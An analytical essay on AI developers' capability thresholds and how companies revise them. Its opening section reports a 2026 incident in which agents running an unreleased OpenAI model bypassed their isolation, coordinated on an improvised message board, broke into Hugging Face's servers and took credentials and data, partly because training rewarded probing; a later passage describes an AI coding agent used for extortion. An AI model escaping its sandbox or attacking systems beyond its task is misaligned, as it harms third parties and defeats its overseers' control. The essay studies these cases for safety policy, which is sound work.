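The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 raises the opposite worry, that a model below the highest level could do serious harm. Whether that happened in this case depends on which models took part and how OpenAI had classified them.

On 21 July, OpenAI named GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model" as involved in the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI's fuller account five weeks later, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), attributes the breach mainly to a research model that OpenAI had never intended to release and now called Internal Model 1. Many copies of it were working as agents on a very hard set of cybersecurity tests. They bypassed the controls meant to isolate them, shared discoveries on an improvised message board, and broke into Hugging Face's servers, where they obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data.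 Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events.

Sol had a smaller part. Agents running on it reproduced one of the attacks and copied some private test data into a public dataset.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July, only days before the break-in, classified Sol as High in cybersecurity but below Critical. In tests, Sol had found flaws and pieces of attacks but could not carry out a complete attack on a well-defended target by itself. OpenAI's August account gave no level for Internal Model 1, although the company had promised in July to take its findings to the Safety Advisory Group and a board committee.

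A model classified below Critical therefore took part in a real break-in. But Sol reproduced an attack instead of devising one, and the damage was far below the thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars that OpenAI counts as severe harm. Sol's conduct is evidence that a model below Critical can cause worrying harm, but not that it can cause a catastrophe.

The case of Internal Model 1 is harder to interpret because its level is unknown. If it was below Critical, OpenAI's top cyber threshold is under-inclusive, at least for harm on this scale, because a model below it led a break-in at another company. If it met the criteria for Critical, as most of the experts Nolan interviewed suspected, the definition may have been adequate. OpenAI would then have failed to apply it in time, or to properly safeguard a model that was still in the laboratory.

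A group of agents may also be able to do things that none of its members could do alone. OpenAI meant most of the agents to work separately, but they shared their discoveries and could continue where others had stopped. Testing them one at a time would have underestimated what they could do together. When OpenAI previewed Sol, it had cautioned that pass marks on tests could not account for every use people might find for a model or every tool they might connect to it. It gave this uncertainty as one reason for stronger safeguards and a gradual release, even though Sol was below Critical.

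The incident also bears on the first step in the chain. OpenAI described Internal Model 1 as comparable in scale to Sol, but the pre-release model it mentioned in July, apparently the same one, was "even more capable". Scale is not quite the same as training compute, but a threshold based on size would probably have put the two models in the same class.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

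The agents' skills only partly explain the incident, because the agents also tended to keep going when they should have stopped. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Many agents already had the answer they needed but continued the attack because they believed the grader would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check.

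OpenAI thinks that training contributed to this behaviour. During a training run that helped produce Internal Model 1, agents increasingly probed for hidden files and looked for weaknesses in their environment, and the training rewarded them for it. Some agents, however, read the message board, judged the activity unethical and declined to join in.

After the incident, OpenAI tested how often a model attacks the surrounding infrastructure while working on such tasks. It found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT customers get. Those additions presumably did not make the model much less skilled, so a capability threshold would probably put it in the same class with or without them. The figure comes from the company's own test of one kind of behaviour and may not hold elsewhere, but even a much smaller difference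 would matter.

A threshold based on success rate can mislead a developer when models differ in how often they attempt attacks. Suppose model A attempts an attack in one run in 10,000 and succeeds half the time, while model B attempts one in every 100 runs and succeeds 5% of the time. Over 100,000 runs, A attempts 10 attacks and succeeds in 5, while B attempts 1,000 and succeeds in 50. A would exceed a threshold set at a 20% success rate and B would fall below it, although B would do ten times as much damage if their successful attacks were equally harmful.

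A model's tendencies matter less when the danger is misuse, because a human attacker already intends harm and will try to get around any tendency to refuse. Capability thresholds therefore suit misuse better than harm that a model causes unprompted. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI partly addresses this weakness, since it also depends on how people use a system.

OpenAI's system card for Sol reported that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended on coding tasks, though still at a low rate. That finding could reasonably affect how closely the company monitors the model, but it doesn't affect whether the model meets OpenAI's description of Critical capability.

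### Rewording the novel-weapons threshold

Developers can also revise a threshold when they think it tracks the wrong thing. In version 3.3 of its policy, which took effect on 26 May 2026, Anthropic changed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern".

The old wording concerned help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record of changes to company documents. Under the new wording, the model must be able to "functionally substitute" for the scarce experts a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. The team must be able to complete the whole project, from design to use, with the model's help.

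This shifts the focus from help in general to a particular bottleneck, and simple arithmetic shows why that could be an improvement. Suppose that a project has five independent steps, and a team has a 90% chance of completing each of the first four. The fifth needs a rare specialist, and without one the team has a 1% chance. Its overall chance of success is

0.9^4 × 0.01 ≈ 0.66%

A model that made the first four steps certain would raise the team's chance of success only to 1%, while one that raised the chance of completing the fifth step to 50% would raise it to about 33%, 50 times the original figure. Both models help the team, but only the second gives the project a substantial chance of success. If real projects are like this, a threshold that covers help in general could be over-inclusive, and the new wording comes closer to the hazard.

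The new threshold relies on Anthropic's claim that scarce expertise is "currently the primary barrier" to such weapons, and it could miss dangerous models if that claim is wrong. If the main barrier were the time it takes to try many designs, a model that made a team several times faster could be very dangerous without replacing any specialist. The same is true if the team already has its specialist. A model might also supply most of a specialist's knowledge, raising the chance of success at the fifth step from 1% to 10%. That would make overall success ten times as likely, but it is doubtful whether such a model "functionally substitutes" for anyone.

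When Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5.2 below this threshold in November, one of its reasons was that speeding up a team's work falls short of replacing an expert. That reason fits the threshold's new wording well, but it would have been weaker under the old wording, because making specialists several times faster sounds like significant help.

ConductAtlas reports that Anthropic called the change a clarification and not a substantive revision. The company may always have had the bottleneck in mind, but the new wording seems to exclude some models that the old wording could have covered. It might also include others, such as a model useful only to a team with more money than a "moderately resourced" one.

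### Moving baselines

Uplift is a comparison, so any threshold that uses it needs a baseline. If the baseline is the best model already available, the threshold rises as models improve, so each new model has to be more capable to count as dangerous.

Suppose a threshold covers models that add at least 70 successes per 10,000 attempts compared with the best existing model. Ten models are released in turn, each adding 50 successes to the previous model's total. None reaches the threshold, but the tenth adds 500 successes compared with a world without any of them. This resembles the sorites argument about checkpoints, except that the conclusion about each model is correct. Because the definition compares each model only with the best existing one, the danger can keep growing without any model reaching the threshold.

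*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites Alaga and Chen (2025) for a warning about this "boiling frog" dynamic, in which total risk from AI rises undetected. The same survey found that developers use different baselines, including human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's previous model, and competitors' models. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) raises particular concern about models whose weights anyone can download. If each such release were allowed to be slightly riskier than the last, total risk could grow exponentially.

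Fixing the baseline prevents this. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates what the risk would be if there were no language models, largely from historical records, and then calculates how much the models add. OpenAI's biological threshold and Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold also have fixed baselines, from 2021 and 2023. But OpenAI's High level for cybersecurity refers only to "existing bottlenecks", so a model might fall below it because an earlier model had already removed them.

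There is a serious argument for the moving baseline, though. If criminals can already download an equally capable model, safeguards on a new one may inconvenience honest users while stopping few criminals. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that a model adds little risk if it only reproduces abilities that are already cheap and easy to get. It also argues that a comparison on the day of release is not enough, since people may later fine-tune the model in ways that weaken its protections.

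The argument is sound for a single release but can fail for an industry. Suppose five companies offer equally dangerous models. Withdrawing any one model would change nothing, because attackers could use the other four, so each company can truthfully say that its model adds no risk. Yet withdrawing all five would remove the risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes how this reasoning could become self-reinforcing if companies also took into account the models they expect rivals to release. Each company could then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

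For this reason, it makes sense to classify a model against a fixed baseline and consider competitors only when deciding how to respond. Anthropic's policy roughly does this. The company promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from other developers' models. If industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic goes ahead partly on the basis of this comparison, it must explain how its models and protections compare with those of its competitors, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Stelling and colleagues gave Google DeepMind a lower score for risk tolerance because version 3.0 of its framework let the company justify deployment by comparison with competitors.

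Baselines can also fall. Suppose AI research would have slowed to half its former pace without help from AI, and AI doubles that slower rate. Progress is then no faster than before. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy makes clear that this would not meet the threshold for automated research, because the trend might continue instead of accelerating. That is reasonable for a threshold meant to detect runaway progress. However, half of the company's progress would depend on AI systems, so people might still find it hard to supervise the research.

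### The case for measuring capability

The best defence of capability thresholds is that developers have to choose safeguards before any harm occurs, and the other measures available at that stage are mostly worse. Compute is easier to measure but is a less direct indicator of harm. Uplift is a more direct indicator, but a study in which 153 people did eight weeks of laboratory work produced only a very wide estimate of it. A model's tendencies can change with its instructions, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Thresholds set directly in terms of risk would require estimating all of these at once.

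Capability also has a logical advantage as a criterion, since a model that cannot do something will not do it through misuse, accident or misalignment. A developer that has shown that a model lacks a capability therefore doesn't need to predict anyone's intentions. The argument that a model below the threshold is safe can hold even if many models above it are harmless, as long as few hazardous ones fall below it.

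Schauer's defence of rules also gives some support to capability thresholds. A developer that ignored its thresholds and asked instead whether each model was really dangerous would be judging its own product, often just before a profitable release. A written description of a capability leaves less room for wishful thinking, and outsiders can at least compare it with the test results.

These are good reasons to use capability thresholds, but they favour low ones. In the example of 20 models, suppose that a lower threshold would catch the one hazardous model that was missed, along with four more harmless ones. At 2 units each, safeguards for these five models would cost 10 units and avert a loss of 50. But this works only if the missed model is close to the original threshold. If it is hazardous because it is unusually persistent, or because thousands of copies can pool their work, it could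 be anywhere among the 12 models below that threshold. The developer would then need a separate criterion for how the model behaves or how people deploy it.

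## Who writes and revises the definitions

To lower a threshold, or add one for how a model behaves, a company has to revise its framework. The same company tests the model and pays for the stronger safeguards, so it gains if the model falls below the threshold. This conflict of interest is why Walton and Macagno's question about "merely stipulative or biased" definitions matters for safety frameworks.

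### Stipulative, précising and persuasive definitions

Walton takes five types of definition from a logic textbook. A lexical definition reports what a word already means, as a dictionary does. A theoretical definition places the word within a theory, as when physicists define heat as the random motion of molecules. The other three types bear more directly on thresholds:

- A stipulative definition assigns a meaning by decision. Economists may stipulate that a recession is two quarters of negative growth.
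- A précising definition settles the borderline cases of a vague word. Counting help as "significant" from 70 extra successes per 10,000 would do this.
- A persuasive definition gives a word a loaded meaning in order to take a side.

The philosopher Charles Stevenson introduced the idea of persuasive definition in 1938. Pruś and Macagno (2024), in *When Meaning Becomes Controversial*, retell his example of someone who redefines "culture" as imaginative sensitivity. Under the new definition, an illiterate but original person counts as cultured and receives the praise the word still carries.

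A company can stipulate what "High" means in its own framework, and nobody can call it false. But "below High" sounds reassuring both before and after the company changes the definition. If the new definition raises the threshold, the company can keep using the reassuring label while avoiding the safeguards. The revision then works like a persuasive definition, even if nobody meant to mislead.

### How Pluto stopped being a planet

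In August 2006, the International Astronomical Union voted that a planet must orbit the sun, be massive enough to be nearly round, and have cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit. Pluto's size and orbit had not changed, but it fails the last condition, so it became a "dwarf planet", which is not a planet under the new definition.

The astronomers acted because they had discovered Eris, which they then thought was larger than Pluto, and it seemed inconsistent to count Pluto as a planet but not Eris. An earlier draft of their definition did not require a planet to have cleared its neighbourhood. That draft would have kept Pluto and added three more bodies, making 12 planets instead of eight, with a dozen or more further candidates.

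Walton doubts that the new definition was purely stipulative, because people used evidence to argue for and against it. He thinks it fits best as a précising or theoretical definition. Only 424 of the union's more than 9,000 members voted on the definition, and within five days over 300 scientists had signed a petition against it. One critic pointed out that Pluto crosses Neptune's orbit, so Neptune had arguably not cleared its neighbourhood either.

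Steven Soter suggested a numerical definition, under which a planet must account for more than 99% of the mass in its orbital zone. He added that the exact figure was not critical, since other cut-offs would produce the same list. Such a definition is hard to rig because nothing in the solar system lies close to the cut-off. AI models have no such gap, since each release is often only slightly more capable than the last, and a small change in a definition's wording can therefore decide how a model is classified.

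### Who may define golf

Casey Martin, a professional golfer with a circulatory disorder, asked in 1997 to use a cart in tournaments. The PGA Tour refused, arguing that walking was an integral part of the game. Martin won in the United States Supreme Court in 2001. Justice Stevens held that the essence of golf was shot-making, while Justice Scalia wanted to let the sport's ruling body decide what golf is.

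Scalia's view suits questions about compliance better than those about safety, because having the authority to define a term does not make anyone right about which models are dangerous.

Pruś and Macagno use this dispute and four others, including the one about vehicles in the park, to develop eight questions for judging a definition. In shortened form, they are:

1. Is the principle of classification explicit, and is it a definition or only a sign?
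2. What exactly does the term refer to in this context?
3. What type of definition is it, and does it suit its purpose?
4. Does it capture the meaning of the term without formal faults such as obscurity?
5. Are its consequences acceptable, and whose interests does it serve?
6. What reason supports it, and is that reason stronger than the reasons for the alternatives?
7. Who has the authority to define the term?
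8. Does the thing in question actually have the defining property?

The questions about interests, reasons and authority are the most useful for judging a company's revisions. Even a clear and formally perfect definition can fail on all three.

### What OpenAI changed in April 2025

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set four risk levels, from Low to Critical, in each of four areas: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and model autonomy. OpenAI could release a model only if its risk with safeguards was Medium or below. The April 2025 version kept only High and Critical, dropped persuasion, and reworded much of the rest. The table shows four of the changes.

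| Ability | December 2023 | April 2025 | Effect on the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | High if the model matches a "country-wide change agent"; Critical if it can convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest | No threshold | Removed |
| Helping an expert develop a new biological or chemical threat | High for any novel threat; Critical for a highly dangerous one | Critical for a highly dangerous one; otherwise no level | Raised |
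| Finding and exploiting unknown software flaws | Critical if the model can do it "across all software projects" | Critical if it can do it in many hardened, critical systems | Lowered |
| Automating AI research | Critical if fully autonomous, for example finding and confirming a doubling of compute efficiency | Critical if superhuman, or if a generation of progress takes a fifth of the 2024 time for several months | Raised |

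OpenAI's explanation that Low and Medium had played no part in its operations seems odd at first, because the 2023 rule named Medium as the highest score a model could have at release. OpenAI could reply that "Medium or below" means "below High", so a single line has the same effect. Losing the score itself mattered more. In 2023, OpenAI planned to rerun its capability tests on the model with safeguards in place, but it now called this approach "flawed" and promised to assess each safeguard more thoroughly. The criticism is plausible, since a model that refuses ordinary test questions may still answer a determined attacker. But the requirement to "sufficiently minimize" the risk is vaguer than a score of Medium.

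In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, his comparison of the two texts, Mowshowitz regrets losing the lower levels for another reason. He had used them to rate GPT-4 Turbo between about 1.5 and 2.2 in the various areas, on a scale where 4 was Critical. With only High and Critical, a model far below High gets the same label as one just short of it.

OpenAI dropped persuasion on the grounds that it did not meet the criteria for inclusion. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that the company would handle the risk through rules on model behaviour, limits on political campaigning, and investigations of misuse. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in the headline of *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company "no longer sees mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk". OpenAI's own claim was narrower, but the change meant that a model could no longer reach a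 threshold for persuasion, however persuasive it became.

OpenAI's explanation is weak. OpenAI introduced the five criteria and used them to exclude persuasion in the same revision, so they were not an independent standard. It also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, but that concerns who should respond, not how severe the harm could be. Mowshowitz suspects that persuasion failed the requirement that harm be immediate or impossible to remedy. He objects that people might not want to undo the harm once a model had persuaded them, and that a model at the old Critical level could presumably convince people that it was not.

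OpenAI's models were close to some of these thresholds. The company rated its o1 model Medium for persuasion in December 2024, one level below High. In April 2025, it wrote that it was "on the cusp" of systems that could create a meaningful risk of severe harm, and by July it was treating ChatGPT agent as High in biology.

### If a rival goes first

The same revision added a clause, with no counterpart in the 2023 text, that lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that such a release would raise the risk for everyone and limit what its own safeguards could achieve.

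To use the clause, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It must also stay more protective than the other developer and share information to support that claim. The clause was hypothetical when OpenAI wrote it, because the company had not yet placed any of its models at High.

OpenAI's provision for responding to a rival with weaker safeguards leaves every capability threshold where it was but loosens the safeguards required above it. The condition that OpenAI's safeguards remain stronger than the rival's is not demanding by itself. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 90% of attempted misuse and the rival's stopped 10%, that condition would let OpenAI drop to 11%. The condition about overall risk should prevent this, but OpenAI decides whether it has met that condition.

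### Anthropic splits a threshold

Until March 2025, Anthropic had a single threshold for AI research. A model could reach it either by automating the work of an entry-level researcher or by dramatically accelerating AI progress. Version 2.1 of its policy made these separate thresholds, AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5. The lower one required ASL-3 security and a written case about misalignment. The upper one required at least ASL-4 security, which is meant to stop states from stealing the model.

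Anthropic said the split clarified which abilities would need more than ASL-3 protection. The split is easy to defend because a single threshold has to treat an AI that does a junior employee's job the same as one that transforms the pace of research, though the first is less alarming. No model moved to a lower tier, since all of Anthropic's models were then on ASL-2.

The split mattered when Anthropic had trouble ruling out AI R&D-4 for Claude Opus 4.6, because the company already had ASL-3 security. If AI R&D-4 had required ASL-4 security, the same uncertainty would have cost far more. The change was reasonable and also saved the company money, so a revision that saves money is not necessarily biased.

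### Google DeepMind narrows its levels

In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025), Flynn, King and Dragan announced that Google DeepMind had "sharpened" its Critical Capability Levels to identify the threats that needed the most rigorous governance and mitigation. The company would still apply some protections before a model reached one of these levels.

In cybersecurity, for example, the earlier definition covered a model that cut the cost of high-impact attacks by a factor of ten or more. The new one requires enough help to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. A model that cut costs tenfold without adding that much harm would have met the old definition but not the new one. The new wording describes the hazard more directly, but it is harder to check because testers can estimate costs more easily than expected harm. Earlier in 2025, Google DeepMind's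 Gemini 2.5 Pro had already passed the early-warning mark for the cyber level, though not the level itself.

Other parts of the revision made the framework stricter. Google DeepMind added a level for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework. It also extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research. In April 2026, it added lower levels to catch less extreme risks sooner, a year after OpenAI removed its own lower levels.

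Anthropic took a third position, writing in version 2.1 that persuasion was not yet understood well enough to include. A highly persuasive model could therefore reach a threshold at Google DeepMind but not at OpenAI or Anthropic, much as Pluto's status as a planet depended on which draft definition was used.

### Do the thresholds move out of the way?

All three companies revised their thresholds between March and September 2025. In the same period, Anthropic and OpenAI first treated models as above a threshold because they could not rule out that the models had crossed it. Anthropic's 2026 revisions also came as its models neared the thresholds being revised. Critics can point to this timing and argue that if a company rewrites a threshold whenever a model approaches it, the threshold may never require the company to do anything it does not already want to do.

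The companies' best reply is that the early definitions were guesses. OpenAI called its 2023 levels "speculative" and promised to refine them. Nobody had tested a model near the High level then, and a developer learns most about a threshold when its models get close to it. An honest company would therefore revise its definitions at about the same time as a dishonest one, so outsiders cannot tell them apart by the timing.

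The direction of the changes is somewhat better evidence, since honest corrections should sometimes make a framework stricter. Three of the four OpenAI changes in the table loosened it and one tightened it. If honest corrections were equally likely to loosen or tighten a framework, at least three of four would loosen it about 31% of the time (5/16). That happens far too often to prove bias, and the four changes aren't independent or a random sample. Honest corrections might also tend to loosen a framework if its first draft was deliberately cautious.

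A company that says its old threshold was too low should be able to describe something harmless that the threshold would have caught. OpenAI's change to the cyber level looks like a genuine correction, because hardly any attacker needs to break all the software in the world to cause a catastrophe. The change to the AI research level is harder to justify. Mowshowitz argues that the old criteria already described emergencies and that the new measure of speed would trigger too late. If each generation took four weeks, a company that waited several months to confirm the trend would have gone through about three generations of models.

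### Testing a revision

Readers can check a revision most easily when the developer publishes the old and new wording side by side, with a reason for each difference. OpenAI's 2025 framework has a change log with 12 items, but Mowshowitz warns that it is incomplete. The log includes the removal of persuasion but omits that helping an expert with a less dangerous new threat no longer counts as High. Under the 2023 framework, a team proposing a change had to submit the new text with a summary of the evidence for and against the change. The 2025 version specifies only that the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation.

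A company should also classify its existing models under both wordings. The astronomers could do this before they voted, because they knew which bodies each draft would admit. If a model drops below the line under the new wording, the company should have to explain why that model is safe with less protection. The result would often be reassuring but uninformative, because a company can revise a threshold before any model reaches it. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI's models were probably below High under both texts. The comparison should therefore include the models the company expects to build next and some hypothetical ones. A model that could double compute efficiency without human help, but was not a superhuman scientist, would have revealed the change to OpenAI's research threshold.

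These two tests show what a revision does, but someone still has to decide whether to accept it. OpenAI makes that decision internally, and its leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group. An outside body could approve revisions instead, although it would need access to confidential evidence and might take months. To limit the delay, a company could adopt stricter definitions at once and seek approval only for looser ones. Until a looser definition was approved, the company would keep applying the old one to any model whose classification would change.

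## Whether the lighter safeguards are enough

The adequacy premise is that the lighter tier of safeguards keeps the risk of every model below the threshold acceptable. This is a demanding claim because the safeguards have to be enough for the most dangerous model in the class, not just the average one. Even if an outside body had approved the definition of the threshold, a model that fell below it could still be too dangerous for the safeguards it gets.

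### The jump at the threshold

A model's danger may grow gradually with its capability, but its safeguards change all at once when it crosses a threshold. In a hypothetical example, the threshold is 100 points on a capability scale. Under the lighter safeguards, a model causes an expected loss of 1 unit a year for each point. The heavier safeguards prevent 90% of that loss.

| Model's capability | Safeguard tier | Expected yearly loss |
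|---|---|---|
| 50 | Lighter | 50 |
| 99 | Lighter | 99 |
| 100 | Heavier | 10 |
| 150 | Heavier | 15 |

The model at 99 has nearly ten times the expected loss of the slightly more capable model at 100. If the highest tolerable loss is 50 units, the adequacy premise is false for every model from 51 to 99, and the threshold should be just above 50. The jump also gives a developer an incentive to trim a model from 101 points to 99, which would free the company from the heavier tier but raise the expected loss from about 10 units to 99.

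A safety buffer, such as the requirement in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy that models be "sufficiently far away" from a threshold, lowers the effective threshold. If it drops to 80, a model at 79 becomes the worst case, and someone still has to show that the lighter safeguards are enough for that model.

According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI describes its protections for a model at the High level in a Safeguards Report, and its Safety Advisory Group assesses the residual risk, which is the risk left with those safeguards in place. For a model with low test scores, the group may recommend no further action. OpenAI therefore examines safeguards most closely for the models that have the strongest ones. This is a sensible use of time when most models are far below High, but it works poorly for a model just short of that level.

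### Google DeepMind's lower step

On 17 April 2026, Google DeepMind added Tracked Capability Levels for some areas of risk to its framework. These levels are below the Critical Capability Levels, and Flynn and colleagues describe them as a way to "spot and evaluate potential less extreme risks sooner".

Adding a lower step can shrink the jump. If models in the example that score from 50 to 99 points get intermediate safeguards that prevent 60% of the loss, the model at 99 causes about 40 units of loss instead of 99. The largest loss then comes from the model at 49 and is about half what it was.

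This works only if a model that reaches the lower step gets more protection. If it only gets more tests, the expected loss stays at 99 until the company acts on the results. Flynn and colleagues describe evaluations for the tracked levels rather than a fixed set of safeguards, although they add that Google DeepMind already applies some protections before a model reaches a critical level. The tests are still useful because they make the company study models in the range where the adequacy premise is most likely to fail.

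A developer could keep adding steps until the jumps between them were tiny. But each step needs a definition and evidence, so each has its own borderline models.

### Abilities that combine

Developers set separate thresholds for separate abilities, whereas an attacker can use all of a model's abilities together. Consider an attack on a company that requires tricking an employee into revealing a password, finding a flaw in the internal network, and copying data without setting off an alarm. An unskilled attacker has a 10% chance at the first step, 20% at the second and 10% at the third:

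0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.2%

A model that doubles each of these chances raises the overall figure to

0.2 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 1.6%

The attacker is now eight times as likely to succeed. If the developer sets the threshold for each ability at a threefold improvement, the model is below all three. In the earlier example about novel weapons, by contrast, a single step stopped nearly everyone, so modest help with the other steps hardly mattered.

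*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a real attack that drew on several abilities. In early 2025, a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to extort money from 17 organisations in one month. The agent scanned thousands of network entry points, stole credentials, wrote malware that avoided detection, and composed a ransom note for each victim, with demands of up to $500,000. Writing a ransom note is not a dangerous capability by itself, but it helped make the operation easy to repeat.

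A model's skill in one area can also weaken the safeguards against a danger in another. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing (isolating a model from other systems) alone to contain highly capable models. Two models might do equally well on biology tests, but if one is much better at hacking, safeguards that work on the other may fail on it. A developer therefore cannot use biology tests alone to show that its biology safeguards are adequate.

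### More users, more risk

A model's capability level stays the same when its developer opens it to more people, but the total risk can rise greatly. If each user has a one-in-10-million chance per year of doing serious harm with the model despite the lighter safeguards, the expected number of such events is 0.0001 a year with 1,000 trusted testers and 50 a year with 500 million users. Trusted testers are presumably less likely than the public to misuse a model, so the real difference would be even larger.

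Risk also adds up across models. If ten models below the threshold each carry an independent 1% yearly chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster that year is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6%. Someone could reasonably accept the risk from any one of these models but not the combined risk.

### The objection from MIRI

In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue that developers never estimate this total. They examined five frameworks, including Anthropic's March 2025 policy and OpenAI's original 2023 framework. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, published the essay in a series that represents its writers' views rather than the institute's.

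They argue that testing below the ASL-3 thresholds does not show that a model needs only ASL-2, because tests can miss abilities. This directly challenges the adequacy premise. They add that companies guard against a list of dangers that may be incomplete. To justify going ahead, a company would have to estimate the chance that it has failed to anticipate a dangerous ability, the chance that it has failed to detect one, the chance that it cannot provide adequate protection, and the risk left after all available protections.

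Collman and colleagues' clearest example is Anthropic's treatment of persuasion. The company's policy promised a compelling case against unexamined threats, but left out highly persuasive AI, which it considered too poorly understood. They reply that a lack of understanding is no evidence that the risk is small. They would accept an argument that the risk of catastrophe from persuasion was below some stated percentage. They also reprint sentences from the frameworks with the missing qualifications added, so that ASL-2 becomes the standard Anthropic *believes* is appropriate for its models.

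Developers can answer that nobody yet knows how to produce good risk estimates. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, by Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, describes estimates of AI risk as highly unreliable and capabilities as easier to evaluate. A company that had to publish an estimate would also have a reason to make it low. A clear capability threshold might therefore protect people better than an invented probability.

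This is a good defence of using capability thresholds to make decisions, but it does not support the premise that the lighter safeguards are adequate. If a company's honest estimate of the remaining risk runs from one in a million to one in a hundred, the company has learned that it cannot yet show that they are adequate. Collman and colleagues similarly ask for a number, even if it is a guess, to be revised as understanding improves.

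The objection matters less for a model that can barely answer undergraduate questions, since its remaining risk is small by almost any estimate. Collman and colleagues also suspect that an honest accounting would show the companies' total risk to be unacceptable. Readers who doubt this can still agree that the companies should do the accounting.

### Thresholds for risk itself

A developer could avoid some of these problems by stating how much risk it will tolerate and comparing each model's estimated risk with that limit. Safety regulators in other industries already use such limits. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Britain's nuclear regulator regards the risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below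 one in a million.

Koessler and colleagues recommend using such limits mainly to set capability thresholds. A developer would first choose how much risk to tolerate. It would then identify how a model's abilities could lead to harm, and estimate how capable a model with given safeguards could become before its risk exceeded the limit.

Here is how that might go for a biological weapon, with invented figures. The developer will tolerate a one-in-10,000 yearly chance that its model leads to an attack. It expects 20 people a year to seek the model's help with one, and thinks that the lighter tier stops half of them. If *x* is the amount by which the model raises each remaining person's chance of success, the limit requires approximately

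20 × 0.5 × *x* ≤ 0.0001

*x* ≤ 0.00001

That is 0.1 extra successes per 10,000 people. A heavier tier that stopped 99% of them would allow 5 per 10,000, or 50 times as many. The threshold between the tiers therefore belongs at 0.1, where the lighter tier stops meeting the limit. If the inputs are right, a threshold set this way has the adequacy premise built in.

The example also shows why Koessler and colleagues would not let risk estimates alone decide the matter. The results of the largest laboratory trial with novices were consistent with anything from 200 fewer successes per 10,000 to 890 more, so no trial of that size could detect a difference of 0.1. Estimates of how many people would attempt an attack are no more certain.

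Setting the limit also means weighing harms against benefits, deciding how much to spend on safeguards, and choosing how cautious to be under uncertainty. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to make these choices. But if a company states its own limit beforehand, it will at least find it harder to call whatever risk remains acceptable after the results come in.

### A small network for phishing

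Jackson and colleagues argue that many existing cyber thresholds rely only on capability tests or narrow scenarios. They propose using Bayesian networks to combine uncertain evidence about cyber risk. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables with arrows from causes to effects. Each variable has a table of probabilities that depends on the variables pointing to it. The paper applies the method to phishing, in which attackers use deceptive messages to steal passwords or money.

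The fragment below uses invented numbers. Two variables affect whether a phishing campaign steals a password: whether the model can write convincing personal messages, and whether the target has strong email defences.

| Can the model write convincing messages? | Does the target have strong defences? | Chance of a stolen password |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 10% |
| Yes | No | 40% |
| No | Yes | 2% |
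| No | No | 10% |

The developer thinks there is a 70% chance that its model can write such messages, and that 40% of targets have strong defences. If the model has the ability, the average campaign succeeds 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 40% = 28% of the time. If it lacks the ability, the figure is 0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 10% = 6.8%. The overall chance is

0.7 × 28% + 0.3 × 6.8% ≈ 22%

Now the model fails a writing test. Models with the ability fail this test 20% of the time, and models without it fail 90% of the time. The developer should lower its estimate that the model has the ability to

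(0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9) ≈ 34%

The chance of a stolen password then falls to about 14%, so the failed test would move the model from above a 15% risk threshold to below it. Under a pass-or-fail rule, the same result would have counted as proof that the model lacked the ability.

Better defences can have a similar effect. If the developer had never run the test, but 90% of targets had strong defences, the chance would be about 10%. The model would be just as capable, but less useful to an attacker.

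Every figure in such a network needs a source, and some sources will be experts' guesses. The network lets readers see which guesses matter most. But it cannot include an attack method that nobody has thought of, so it only partly answers Collman and colleagues.

### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic moved towards assessing risk directly in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its safety framework replaced much of its system of safety levels. The company now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers what the models can do, how they might cause harm and which protections are working, and rates the overall risk. In effect, Anthropic has to argue openly that its safeguards are adequate, instead of inferring that a model is safe because it falls below a threshold.

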